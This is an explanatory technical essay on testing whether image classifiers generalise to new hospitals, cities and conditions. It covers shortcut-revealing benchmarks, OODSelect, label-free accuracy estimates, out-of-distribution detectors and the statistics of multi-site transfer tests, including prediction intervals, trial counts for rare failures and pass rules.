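*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to avoid shortcuts, using seven datasets that each contain images from several sources. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training images, did as well as the best of the specialised methods when it was carefully implemented. The specialised methods might be expected to do better, because shortcuts should make models fail in new conditions.

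Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that in most of the benchmarks, the same shortcut works in both the training and the test images. If cows stand on grass in both, a model that relies on grass will pass. The researchers offer this as an alternative to the interpretation that shortcuts rarely do much harm in practice. They call such a benchmark misspecified because it cannot reveal the fault it is supposed to test for.

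They derive a condition that a test must meet to reveal reliance on shortcuts. The link between the shortcut and the label must reverse in the new data, or become weak enough relative to the noise, as the same group explained in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*.

A simplified case with two independent cues shows how weak is weak enough. Suppose each cue is a number that averages above zero for diseased patients and equally far below zero for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The real sign of disease has average strength a everywhere. The shortcut has strength b in the training data and b′ in the new place. If both groups of patients are equally common, the most accurate model in training multiplies the real cue by a and the shortcut by b, and adds the results. In the new place, it does worse than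 a model that ignores the shortcut when

(a² + bb′) / √(a² + b²) < a

With a = b = 1, the model that uses the shortcut has 92% accuracy in training, compared with 84% for the model that ignores it. The condition then becomes b′ < 0.41. If the shortcut keeps 80% of its strength in the new place, the model that uses it is still more accurate there, with 90% accuracy against 84%, so the benchmark ranks it higher despite its reliance on the shortcut. Its accuracy falls to 76% if the shortcut carries no information there, and to 50% if the shortcut reverses completely.

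Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when their condition holds. They checked leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI reports that they advise preferring benchmarks that don't show it and not averaging results over several datasets. To find better test data, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that may break previously stable associations.

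The argument explains why a benchmark can give false reassurance about shortcuts, but a missing line does not prove that a benchmark tests them, because noisy labels or a small number of distinct slides can also remove the line. A benchmark with a line may still be the right test for a particular buyer. If a shortcut keeps its strength in every hospital where a model will run, a test that preserves the shortcut will correctly predict how the model performs, though the buyer would have to be confident that the shortcut will last.

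### How OODSelect finds hidden failures

The shortcut may fail on some images in a benchmark even if it works on most of them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such images. It searches the new images for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

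The researchers train many models and record in a table whether each model labels each new image correctly. Suppose three models have in-distribution accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. An image that only the 90% model gets right fits the usual trend, while an image that only the 80% model gets right goes against it. A subset with enough images of the second kind will show an inverse correlation.

Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the method gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the weighted images is the total weight of those it gets right, divided by the total weight of all the images. The software then adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

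r(s) + λ (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

where r(s) is the correlation across models between in-distribution accuracy and weighted accuracy, both transformed with Φ⁻¹. S is the desired number of images, and λ controls how strongly the method enforces it. Most weights end up near 0 or 1, which leaves a subset of about S images.

For the chest X-ray experiment, the team trained 1,800 models on four public collections to detect whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. They then tested the models on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the training collections and accuracy on all the new X-rays was 0.86. When the new X-rays were limited to a chosen subset of 55,000 (77%), the correlation was −0.60.

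The value of −0.60 comes from a graph in the paper, but the paper's full table of results gives −0.46 for the same number of X-rays. The table below uses the full results and includes rank correlations, which a few very poor models cannot dominate.

| New images | Number selected | Correlation, all images | Correlation, selected images | Rank correlation, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 30,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
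| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Wildlife at a new camera trap | 1,000 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 30,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Sketches of objects | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The result for 30,000 X-rays is much stronger than the headline result for 55,000. At the new camera trap, the correlation fell from 0.89 to −0.77, but the rank correlation of −0.22 is not clearly different from zero. Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions do not change when they use rank correlations, which is true for the X-rays. But the rank correlation is positive at hospital 5 and for the sketches, so the inverse relationship in those two cases may depend on a few unusual models.

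These correlations also do not measure how much accuracy is lost. If one model is 2 percentage points more accurate than another on all the X-rays, but 1 point less accurate on a subset containing 77% of them, it must be about 12 points more accurate on the remaining 23%. The correlation can be close to −1 even when losses on the subset are this small, if they are consistent, so a hospital would need to know the accuracy itself.

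### Could the search have created the result?

One objection is that anyone who searches 71,433 images for an inverse correlation will find one, because some images will go against the trend by chance and selecting those images will produce an apparent reversal.

Salaudeen and colleagues checked whether the reversal was only an accident of the models used to select the images. They used 60% of the models for selection, 20% to tune the method and the last 20% to calculate the reported correlations. An accidental reversal should have disappeared in the models not used for selection. Because models in the three groups could still resemble one another, the team also selected the images with some families of network and tested with others. On the X-rays, the inverse correlation became weaker but remained.

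This is good evidence that the pattern is not a fluke of particular models. But the selection and the final test used the same images, so the experiment does not show that the pattern would appear in next year's X-rays. To test that, the researchers would need to find a rule that describes the subset, such as a diagnosis, and apply it to new patients.

The team also compared the chosen subsets with random ones and with the images that models most often got wrong. Random subsets of 30,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.85, so the number of images does not explain the reversal. The 30,000 hardest X-rays had a correlation of 0.26, compared with −0.99 for the chosen ones, so difficulty does not explain it either.

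The comparison with hard images is less convincing for smaller subsets. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays, the reported correlation is zero, probably because every model got all of them wrong, leaving no differences to correlate. The 7,500 hardest had a correlation of −0.44. At hospital 5, the 2,500 hardest tissue images had a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with 0.26 for the 2,500 that OODSelect chose. Difficulty and reversal are therefore less separate than the paper suggests.

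Healthy patients made up 39% of the subset the method selected and 38% overall. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the more accurate models label patients "abnormal" more often at the new hospital. If they did, they would do worse on healthy patients without using any shortcut, and the method would have selected mostly healthy patients.

The clinical evidence is more limited. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the subset differs from the full collection in sex, race, the presence of medical devices and some diagnoses. For example, 68% of the subset had a label in the "pleural other" category, which covers conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all the X-rays. This difference is statistically significant, but with so many X-rays even a modest difference would be. It does not show that the correlation reverses among all patients with such conditions.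 The team also used language models to describe what the selected photographs in other datasets had in common, but they reported that the results were unreliable.

The reversal could also arise because the X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines. A model that has learned the training collections' guidelines very well may disagree more often with MIMIC-CXR's labels, even if it has found the same signs in the lungs. The comparison with hard images can help rule out random labelling errors, but not a consistent difference in what counts as abnormal. Having radiologists relabel a sample of the subset under one set of guidelines would help show whether labelling explains the reversal.

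The replies show that, for the X-rays, a strong positive correlation over a whole collection can hide a large group of images on which the correlation reverses. They do not show that shortcuts cause the reversal, or that a hospital could recognise the affected patients in advance. The preprint describes accuracy on the line as "often" a product of combining different kinds of images, while the version published at NeurIPS says only that it "can be", which fits the evidence better.

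### What an evaluator may infer from a good score

A good in-distribution score is reasonable evidence that a model can do its task on data like the developer's. It is also a reasonable basis for expecting one model to beat another under new conditions if, for models of the same kind and a similar change of conditions, accuracy after the change has risen linearly with accuracy before it. The evidence for this is strongest when the new images were collected in much the same way as the old ones, and much weaker for tissue images from another hospital.

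To predict a new model's accuracy in a new setting, an evaluator needs labelled results from that setting for several comparable models. The evaluator can then fit a line relating those models' original accuracy to their accuracy in the new setting, but must allow for the new model falling above or below it. A model with unusual pretraining may not follow the line at all. If the evaluator is collecting labelled images anyway, testing the new model on them directly is usually simpler and more reliable.

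A line based on average accuracy cannot rule out a reversal among some patients or in some kinds of scene. An evaluator should therefore ask for separate results for groups chosen before the test, such as patients not yet treated or pedestrians at night. OODSelect could help suggest such groups, but it needs labelled images and hundreds of models, so it suits a research group building a benchmark better than a hospital checking one product.

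Developers should also avoid discarding models on in-distribution accuracy alone. Teney and colleagues point out that many studies keep only the version from each training run that scores highest on this measure. In their waterbirds experiments, the version that did best in the new conditions often came from a different epoch, so a developer following this practice would have discarded it before testing it there.

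## Estimating performance in a new place without labelled images

Unlabelled images from a new city or hospital are usually easy to get, but labelling them is slow and expensive. Several methods therefore estimate a model's accuracy in a new place from its outputs on unlabelled images. The best estimates are often within two or three percentage points of the true accuracy when the new images resemble the old ones. They are much less accurate for a new hospital, or for types of object that were not in the training data.

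### Why every estimate needs an assumption

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under every kind of distribution shift, because the same images are compatible with different accuracies.

Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray "ill" if it contains a certain shadow and "healthy" otherwise. At the old hospital, half the patients are ill, and the shadow appears on 90% of scans from ill patients and 30% of scans from healthy ones, so the model is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, only 36% of scans contain the shadow. If the shadow is still as common as before within each group, then 10% of patients are ill and the model's accuracy is 72%. If instead a scan with the shadow still means a 75% chance of disease and a scan without it a 12.5% chance, as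 at the old hospital, the accuracy is 83%. The unlabelled scans could be identical in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which accuracy is correct.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, but models are often overconfident in new places. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead. ATC produces a single estimate of accuracy from the model, labelled images from the old site that were not used in training, and unlabelled images from the new site.

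Suppose a model classifies eight of ten labelled X-rays from the old hospital correctly, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.58. The error rate is 20%, so ATC picks a threshold with 20% of the images below it, such as 0.70. The two images below the threshold need not be the two that the model got wrong, since only the proportions have to match. On ten unlabelled X-rays from the new hospital, the confidences are 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.77, 0.72, 0.69, 0.63, 0.60 and 0.55. Four are below 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Averaging the ten confidences instead would give an estimate of 76%.

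ATC assumes that the share of images with confidence below the threshold still equals the error rate at the new site. This fails when the model is confidently wrong. If the new hospital's scanner leaves a mark that the model associates with healthy patients, the model may miss disease with high confidence, and ATC will overestimate its accuracy.

In Garg and colleagues' tests, one version of ATC was off by an average of 0.8 points on newly collected ImageNet photographs and 2.7 points on satellite images from other years and regions. On the BREEDS benchmarks, where the subtypes of each class change, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, and the older methods in the comparison had larger errors.

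### Agreement between pairs of models

Two networks agree on an image if they give it the same label, right or wrong, so measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct label. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement to estimate each network's accuracy in the new place. The method needs labelled images from the old place, unlabelled images from the new one, and predictions from at least three networks.

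The software plots each pair's agreement on the new images against its agreement on the old ones, using the same Φ⁻¹ scale as accuracy on the line, and fits a straight line through the points. If the networks' accuracies follow the same line, which is the key assumption, a developer can use it to convert each network's accuracy on the old images into an estimate for the new ones. A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others.

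On satellite images, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement, and the refined method's average error was 1.3 points. Users can also tell when the method's estimates may be unreliable, because if the pairs do not lie close to a line, the accuracies probably don't either. On Camelyon17's tissue images from a new hospital, R² for agreement was only 0.23, and the average error was 5.5 points, which was still lower than ATC's 11.9.

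A developer with only one network can use copies saved during its training, although the estimates are less precise. But the two lines match only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues leave the reason to future research. Networks trained on the same images may also learn the same shortcut. They could then agree on wrong answers in the new place, which would make the estimates too high.

### Error bounds from disagreement

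An assurance body may need a worst case more than a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, calculate an upper limit on the error rate from labelled old images, unlabelled new images and the model's representation or class scores. They train a second, simple classifier, called the critic, to agree with the model on the old images and disagree with it on as many new ones as possible. If such a critic exists, the old data cannot rule out that the critic is right and the model wrong. The limit is

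error at old site + (disagreement on new images − disagreement on old images) + sampling allowance

The sampling allowance is √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)), where n and m are the numbers of old and new images, and δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate exceeds the limit because of an unlucky sample. Suppose the model's error rate is 5% at the old site, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old images and 22% of new ones. With 10,000 images from each site and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 3.4 points and the limit on the model's error rate at the new site is about 28%. With 1,000 images from each, the limit is about 36%.

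The method assumes that the model's true error rate rises by no more than the critic's disagreement with the model does. This is plausible because the critic is trained to find the worst case, whereas the correct labels are not chosen to make the model wrong. The assumption is less plausible for networks trained to represent old and new images alike, because the critic then finds it harder to disagree with the model on new images while agreeing with it on old ones.

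Across 11 benchmarks, the true error rate stayed within the limit in 99% of tests on ordinary networks and 75% of tests on networks of that special kind. On the ordinary networks, four competing estimates, including ATC, were at least as high as the true error rate in only 12% to 30% of tests. An unbiased estimate would be high enough about half the time, so these were usually too low. The limit was more cautious but less precise, averaging 15 points from the true error rate, compared with 7 to 11 for the estimates.

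*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that if training does not find the worst critic, the limit looks tighter than it should and may be false. A developer who searches badly therefore gets a more flattering result, so the assurance body has good reason to run the search itself.

### What ODP-Bench found

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets. It measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, and counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation was above 0.7.

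The table includes two methods besides ATC and agreement. Optimal transport measures how far a model's predicted mix of labels at the new site is from the true mix at the old site. Dispersion measures how far apart the predicted classes are in the model's representation.

| New images | ATC | Agreement | Optimal transport | Dispersion | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 9 |
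| A new set collected like ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 5 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 4 |
| Photographs from new camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 0.78 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on most. At the new hospital, agreement ranked the models in roughly the wrong order. Optimal transport and dispersion worked there, but neither worked on the new ImageNet photographs, so a hospital could not have known in advance which method to trust.

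Optimal transport failed on the chest X-rays because everyone in that group is ill. A good model labels them all ill, so its predictions differ greatly from the old mix of labels, which the method treats as a sign of poor performance. Yu and colleagues think that shortcuts cause many of the failures on subgroups, partly because the methods worked well on single categories of object with no strong shortcut.

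A method that ranks models correctly can still misjudge their accuracy, and the reverse also happens. For tissue images from a new hospital, agreement estimated accuracy with the smallest average error of the methods that Baek and colleagues tested, but it ranked models poorly in ODP-Bench. The two studies used different networks.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Other methods use a detector to score each image separately by how unlike the training data it seems, and flag the image if its score passes a threshold. Some detectors base the score on the model's confidence, and others on the image's distance from the training images in the model's representation.

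Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither low confidence nor an unusual representation reliably indicates that an image comes from a different source. Low confidence means that the label is uncertain, which is also true of many familiar images, such as photographs of several objects. An unfamiliar image can also have a representation similar to those of familiar images. For example, a network can be trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks without learning how dogs differ from cats, and a distance-based detector separated dogs from these three classes barely better than chance (area under the ROC curve 0.54). Across 14 networks, confidence-based detectors that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

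Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images could flag correct answers and miss mistakes, because a model can correctly label a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothes and misread a scan that looks ordinary. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how well detectors find both unfamiliar images and errors. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, separated unfamiliar from familiar images well, with an area under the curve of 0.90, but separated the model's errors from its correct answers no better than chance (0.50). Plain confidence scored 0.85 at finding errors, but only 0.68 at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model had misclassified.

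A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar images. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet in different ways. Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.2%, the level that standard training gives (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, detection worsened slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08), though some detectors declined markedly and others not at all. Most of the networks below 76.2% had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, so the initial improvement may reflect that training rather than accuracy itself. The test images also mainly showed unfamiliar kinds of object, whereas a car in a new city mostly encounters familiar kinds that look different.

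For such changes, Li and colleagues point out that it may be better to make the model classify the images correctly than to flag them. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy under changed conditions fell by more than 10%.

### Distances between sets of images

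An evaluator can also measure how far a whole collection of images has moved. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares the averages and spreads of the images' features. For a single feature with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, its square is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The features can come from a network's representation. For medical scans, they can also be standard measurements of brightness and texture, as in the Fréchet Radiomic Distance.

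These distances do not reflect which features the model uses. If a new scanner brightens every scan, the distance grows, but a model that does not use brightness stays as accurate as before. A small mark in one corner may barely change the distance, yet cause many errors in a model that uses it as a shortcut. Older theoretical limits on error have a related weakness. Rosenfeld and Garg explain that these limits become useless whenever a classifier can perfectly separate old images from new ones, even if the model's accuracy has not changed.

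A distance can track loss of accuracy within one kind of shift, but the relationship may not hold for another. Garg and colleagues tested this using the fall in average confidence as a simple stand-in for distance. On one BREEDS benchmark, they used labelled images of familiar subtypes to fit a line relating this fall to accuracy, then applied it to new subtypes. The estimates were off by 13 points on average, compared with 24 without the fitted line and 10 for ATC, which needed no such labels. To estimate loss of accuracy from the distance between scans, a hospital would therefore need labelled results from several comparable changes of site or scanner.

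### Blended scans and patient-level checks

In 2024, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration introduced decision region analysis, which tries to get more information from a small medical test set. The software takes three scans from patients with the same diagnosis and similar characteristics, and blends them pixel by pixel:

blend = a × scan 1 + b × scan 2 + c × scan 3, where a + b + c = 1

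The model then labels many such blends. If blends of three COVID-positive scans often come out negative, the model leans towards "negative".

The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays from 16 groups of patients to predict sex, race, age group and COVID status. On patients from those groups, the networks were about equally accurate for each class, but the blends showed a lean towards "negative" for COVID and "female" for sex. When the team tested the networks on patients from groups missing from the training data, the area under the ROC curve hardly fell, but the errors shifted in the direction the blends had indicated. For race and age group, the shift was small or absent. In a clinic, a lean towards "negative" means more missed cases.

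The analysis indicates which mistakes to expect, but not how many or which of two models generalises better. The experiment also did not cover differences between hospitals or between types of X-ray equipment.

*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, instead proposes a check on each patient's image, called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a doctor uses an AI device, software would compare the image with the device's training and test images. It would give the test images more weight because the developer has checked the device's answers on them. If the patient's image is an outlier, the doctor could avoid the device, treat its answer with more caution or seek a second opinion. The check would be voluntary, and the training images would stay confidential.

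This is an untested proposal, and Paragon Health Institute acknowledges that the device will not necessarily get an outlier wrong. The comparison would use general visual features so that manufacturers need not reveal how their devices work, but it could therefore miss the features that a particular device depends on. The device's accuracy on the test images most like the patient's would be more informative.

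### Where label-free methods are useful

Label-free methods can help a hospital decide which scans need an extra reading. It could choose those where the model has low confidence, after using labelled local cases to check how many errors this catches. The other scans still need the usual safeguards, because the model makes some errors with high confidence.

These estimation methods can also help an assurance body choose where to test. It could run a model on unlabelled images from 30 hospitals, then spend its labelling budget on the hospitals where estimated performance is lowest or the methods disagree most. It should also add a few hospitals at random, because a model that is confidently wrong may score well on every method's estimate.

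During monitoring, a sudden change in confidence or distance after a scanner upgrade is a good reason to label a fresh sample. If neither changes, that is much weaker evidence that the model still works.

None of this replaces a labelled test, which may need fewer images than expected. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from n randomly chosen, independent labelled images has an average error of about 0.8 × √(0.16/n). Matching the agreement method's 1.3-point error on satellite images would take around 600 images, but matching its 5.5-point error at the new hospital would take only about 35. The labelled sample's margin of error also does not depend on any assumption about how the new hospital differs from the old one.

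## Designing a transfer test

A labelled test at one new hospital shows how well a model works there, but an assurance body usually has to decide about many hospitals or cities where nobody will run a test. It can base that decision on a few tested sites if it treats them as a sample. The body should state the claim, list the conditions that may vary, choose the sites, set the pass rule, keep the test data secret and run the test once. The order matters because anyone who has seen the results can adjust the earlier choices to fit them.

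### Stating the claim and choosing where to test

The claim "the model works at other hospitals" is untestable because it doesn't specify a measure or a set of hospitals. A testable version might be that in at least 90% of a country's breast-screening centres, the software finds at least 85% of cancers at the manufacturer's threshold. For a car, the claim might be that the perception module misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians crossing ahead on city streets by day, in dry or rainy weather.

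The body then lists what may differ between places. The list in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) is for models that predict disease from patient records, but it suits images too. It includes the mix of patients, the make of equipment, the definition of the disease and local treatment. For example, doctors use the Wells score to rule out blood clots in deep veins. Among patients with a low-risk score, 3% had a clot in the hospital clinics where researchers developed it, compared with 12% in general practice. The body should also list any shortcut the model may have learned, such as using hair colour to tell men's faces from women's. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (Hu, Sang and colleagues, 2021), average accuracy at that task fell from 99%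 to 28% when the link between hair colour and sex changed.

Five kinds of weather, four light levels, six road types and three cameras give 360 combinations. Instead of testing them all, a tester can choose a few dozen that include every pair of conditions, such as snow with each camera. This catches failures that occur only when two conditions coincide, but may miss those that require three.

Ideally, the body draws its sites at random from all the places the claim covers, because hospitals that volunteer may have newer scanners and more specialised staff than the rest. The body can add sites it expects to be difficult, but should report them separately so that they do not distort the estimate for ordinary sites.

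### Why sites matter more than images

Suppose a model finds 83%, 87%, 88%, 90%, 90%, 93%, 94% and 95% of cancers at eight hospitals, each with enough patients that chance hardly affects its result. The mean sensitivity is 90% and the standard deviation between hospitals is 4 points. The standard error of the mean is 4/√8, or 1.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%.

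That interval describes the average hospital. A ninth hospital needs to know what to expect on its own patients, and the answer is anything from about 80% to 100%. This wider range is the prediction interval:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true sensitivity between hospitals, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of hospitals minus one. For eight hospitals t is 2.36, so the interval is 90 ± 2.36 × √(16 + 2), or 90 ± 10. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues use this formula in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025). They note that an older version subtracts two from the number of hospitals instead of one, which makes the interval slightly wider.

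Testing more hospitals narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 30 hospitals and the same standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to about 88.5% to 91.5%, but the prediction interval would still run from 82% to 98%. To narrow the prediction interval much further, the developer would need a model whose performance varies less between hospitals, or would need to limit the claim to a more uniform group of hospitals.

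Riley and colleagues examined QRISK2, which predicts heart disease and stroke from patient records, at 364 general practices. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.826 to 0.833), but the prediction interval for a new practice was wider, from 0.76 to 0.88. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* includes an example that gives both intervals.

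Collecting more images from the same hospitals has limited benefit. With 100 cancer patients at each of eight hospitals, the standard error of the mean would be 1.8 points. Unlimited patients at those hospitals would reduce it only to 1.4. Spreading the original 800 patients evenly over 16 hospitals would reduce it to 1.5 and give a better estimate of how much results differ between hospitals.

Small samples make hospitals look more different than they are. With 100 patients per hospital and a true sensitivity of 90%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 3 points, so a true standard deviation of 4 points between hospitals would appear as about 5, or √(4² + 3²). An evaluator has to remove this chance variation before calculating the prediction interval.

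The formula also assumes that the tested hospitals are a random sample of those the claim covers, that they are independent, and that their true sensitivities follow a bell curve. Two hospitals that share scanners and staff provide less information than two unrelated ones. The bell curve can only be approximate, because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea* avoids this problem for a proportion p by calculating the interval for log(p / (1 − p)) and converting back. In the eight-hospital example, this gives roughly 75% to 96%, so changing the scale alone moves the lower limit by 5 percentage points.

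Eight sites are a weak basis for a prediction interval. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true results only on average over many repeated studies. With few sites, many intervals cover nearly all true results and some cover far too few. The standard method's average coverage is also below 95% in that case.

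### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a module misses a share p of pedestrians, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p

This gives 299 trials without a miss for a rate below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%.

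Allowing one miss raises the number of trials needed to show a miss rate below 1% from 299 to 473. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise finds that one more failure in road testing greatly increases the number of trials needed. The tester must choose the plan in advance, because planning 299 trials but extending the test to 473 after one miss gives a module with a 1% miss rate a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

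Deaths are too rare to test for in this way. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how much data it would take to show directly that a car's perception is at least ten times safer than human drivers. The most favourable estimate is 1.5 trillion labelled frames, taken ten metres apart, or 15 billion kilometres of driving. Labelling the frames by hand would cost over €1 trillion. Automatic labelling could cut that cost, but would not reduce the distance driven.

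A developer could try to reduce the testing needed by combining two networks, so that the car fails only if both miss the pedestrian, but the benefit depends on how independent their errors are. If each network misses 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.01%. Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations close to 0.6 between the errors of even their most diverse networks. At that correlation, both would miss about 0.6%, 60 times as many. Their experiments used handwritten characters and small photographs, so the figure for cars may differ, but a developer who relies on independent errors has to show that the errors are independent.

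### Why video frames are not independent trials

A camera running at 30 frames per second records 300 frames in ten seconds. If a module detects the same pedestrian in all of them, the detections count as one successful trial, because the factors that make a pedestrian easy or hard to see change little from one frame to the next.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an aircraft system that looks for no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The system examines 12 images of a sign and confirms it if the network detects it in at least six. The safety target allows two failures per 10,000 taxi runs. If errors in different images were independent, a miss rate of 10% per image would meet the target, because seven or more misses out of 12 would occur about 0.5 times in 10,000. But glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.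 In the extreme case, where the network misses a sign in all 12 images or in none, the same miss rate would make the system fail on 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements, not to verify them. Checking the target directly would take about 15,000 separate taxi runs without a failure.

A standard approximation shows how much information correlated frames contain. If each clip has m frames, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same clip, then

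effective number of trials = total frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*DRIVE-C* (2026), a driving dataset with artificially degraded images, has 78,080 frames in 610 clips of 128 frames each. If the correlation between frames in the same clip were 0.5, the dataset would be equivalent to about 1,200 independent trials. At 0.9, it would be equivalent to about 680. Even these estimates may be too high, because clean and degraded versions of a clip show the same scene.

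Counting encounters also fits better with what causes crashes. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate above about 75% did not further reduce collisions. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. A tester could therefore count an encounter as a failure if the module fails to detect the pedestrian for longer than is safe.

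Encounters can be correlated too. A hundred pedestrians filmed on one rainy evening share the same rain, camera and streets. Even 2,995 successes in one city would be weak evidence of the miss rate in another, so a tester needs many encounters and many places.

### Choosing a pass rule

The same results can pass one reasonable rule and fail another. The table shows the outcome of applying five rules to the results from the eight hospitals. The assumed figures are a sensitivity of 92% for the model in the developer's own test, an average sensitivity of 91% for radiologists at the eight hospitals, and a 95% interval of −4 to +2 percentage points for the difference between model and radiologists.

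| Rule | Requirement | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The confidence interval for the mean lies above 85% | Pass (lower limit 87%) | Good hospitals can hide bad ones |
| Worst group | Every tested hospital reaches 85% | Fail (lowest 83%) | Small groups can fail by chance |
| Largest permitted drop | No hospital is more than 10 points below the developer's result | Pass (largest drop 9 points) | A model that is poor everywhere can pass |
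| Share of new sites | At least 90% of hospitals should reach 85% | Fail (about 86%) | The estimate depends on the assumed distribution |
| Non-inferiority to people | The model is less than 5 points below radiologists | Pass (at worst 4 points below) | People may not be good enough |

The average across hospitals suits a health ministry that wants to know how many cancers the software would find nationally. It is less suitable for licensing, because patients attend a particular hospital. A limit on the drop in performance can pass the worse model and fail the better one. With a five-point limit, a model that falls from 70% to 66% passes, while one that falls from 95% to 88% fails. A large drop is a good reason to investigate, but the rule also needs a minimum level of performance.

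Siemens and colleagues propose reporting the expected share of new sites beyond a threshold, though for medical treatments. This share most directly matches the claim about nine out of ten screening centres. For most licensing decisions, a sensible rule would combine it with a minimum for each important group of patients or driving conditions.

Non-inferiority means that the model may be slightly worse than people, but by less than a margin fixed in advance. The whole confidence interval for the difference must lie within the margin, so a small, imprecise test is hard to pass. If the rule only requires "no significant difference", a small test is easy to pass because it will rarely find one. The comparison should test the model and the readers on the same cases, and the readers should be a representative sample, since radiologists vary in skill.

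Matching people may also be too low a standard. Gottschalk and colleagues quote a German ethics commission that would approve automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving. They assume that the public will want machines to fail 10 to 100 times less often than people, but call this figure a guess that needs research and debate.

### Testing many groups

A worst-group rule becomes harder to pass as the number of groups grows, even if the model is equally good in all of them. For example, a model with a true sensitivity of 90% in each of 20 groups, tested on 50 patients per group, has a 12% chance of scoring below 85% in any given group and a 93% chance of doing so in at least one.

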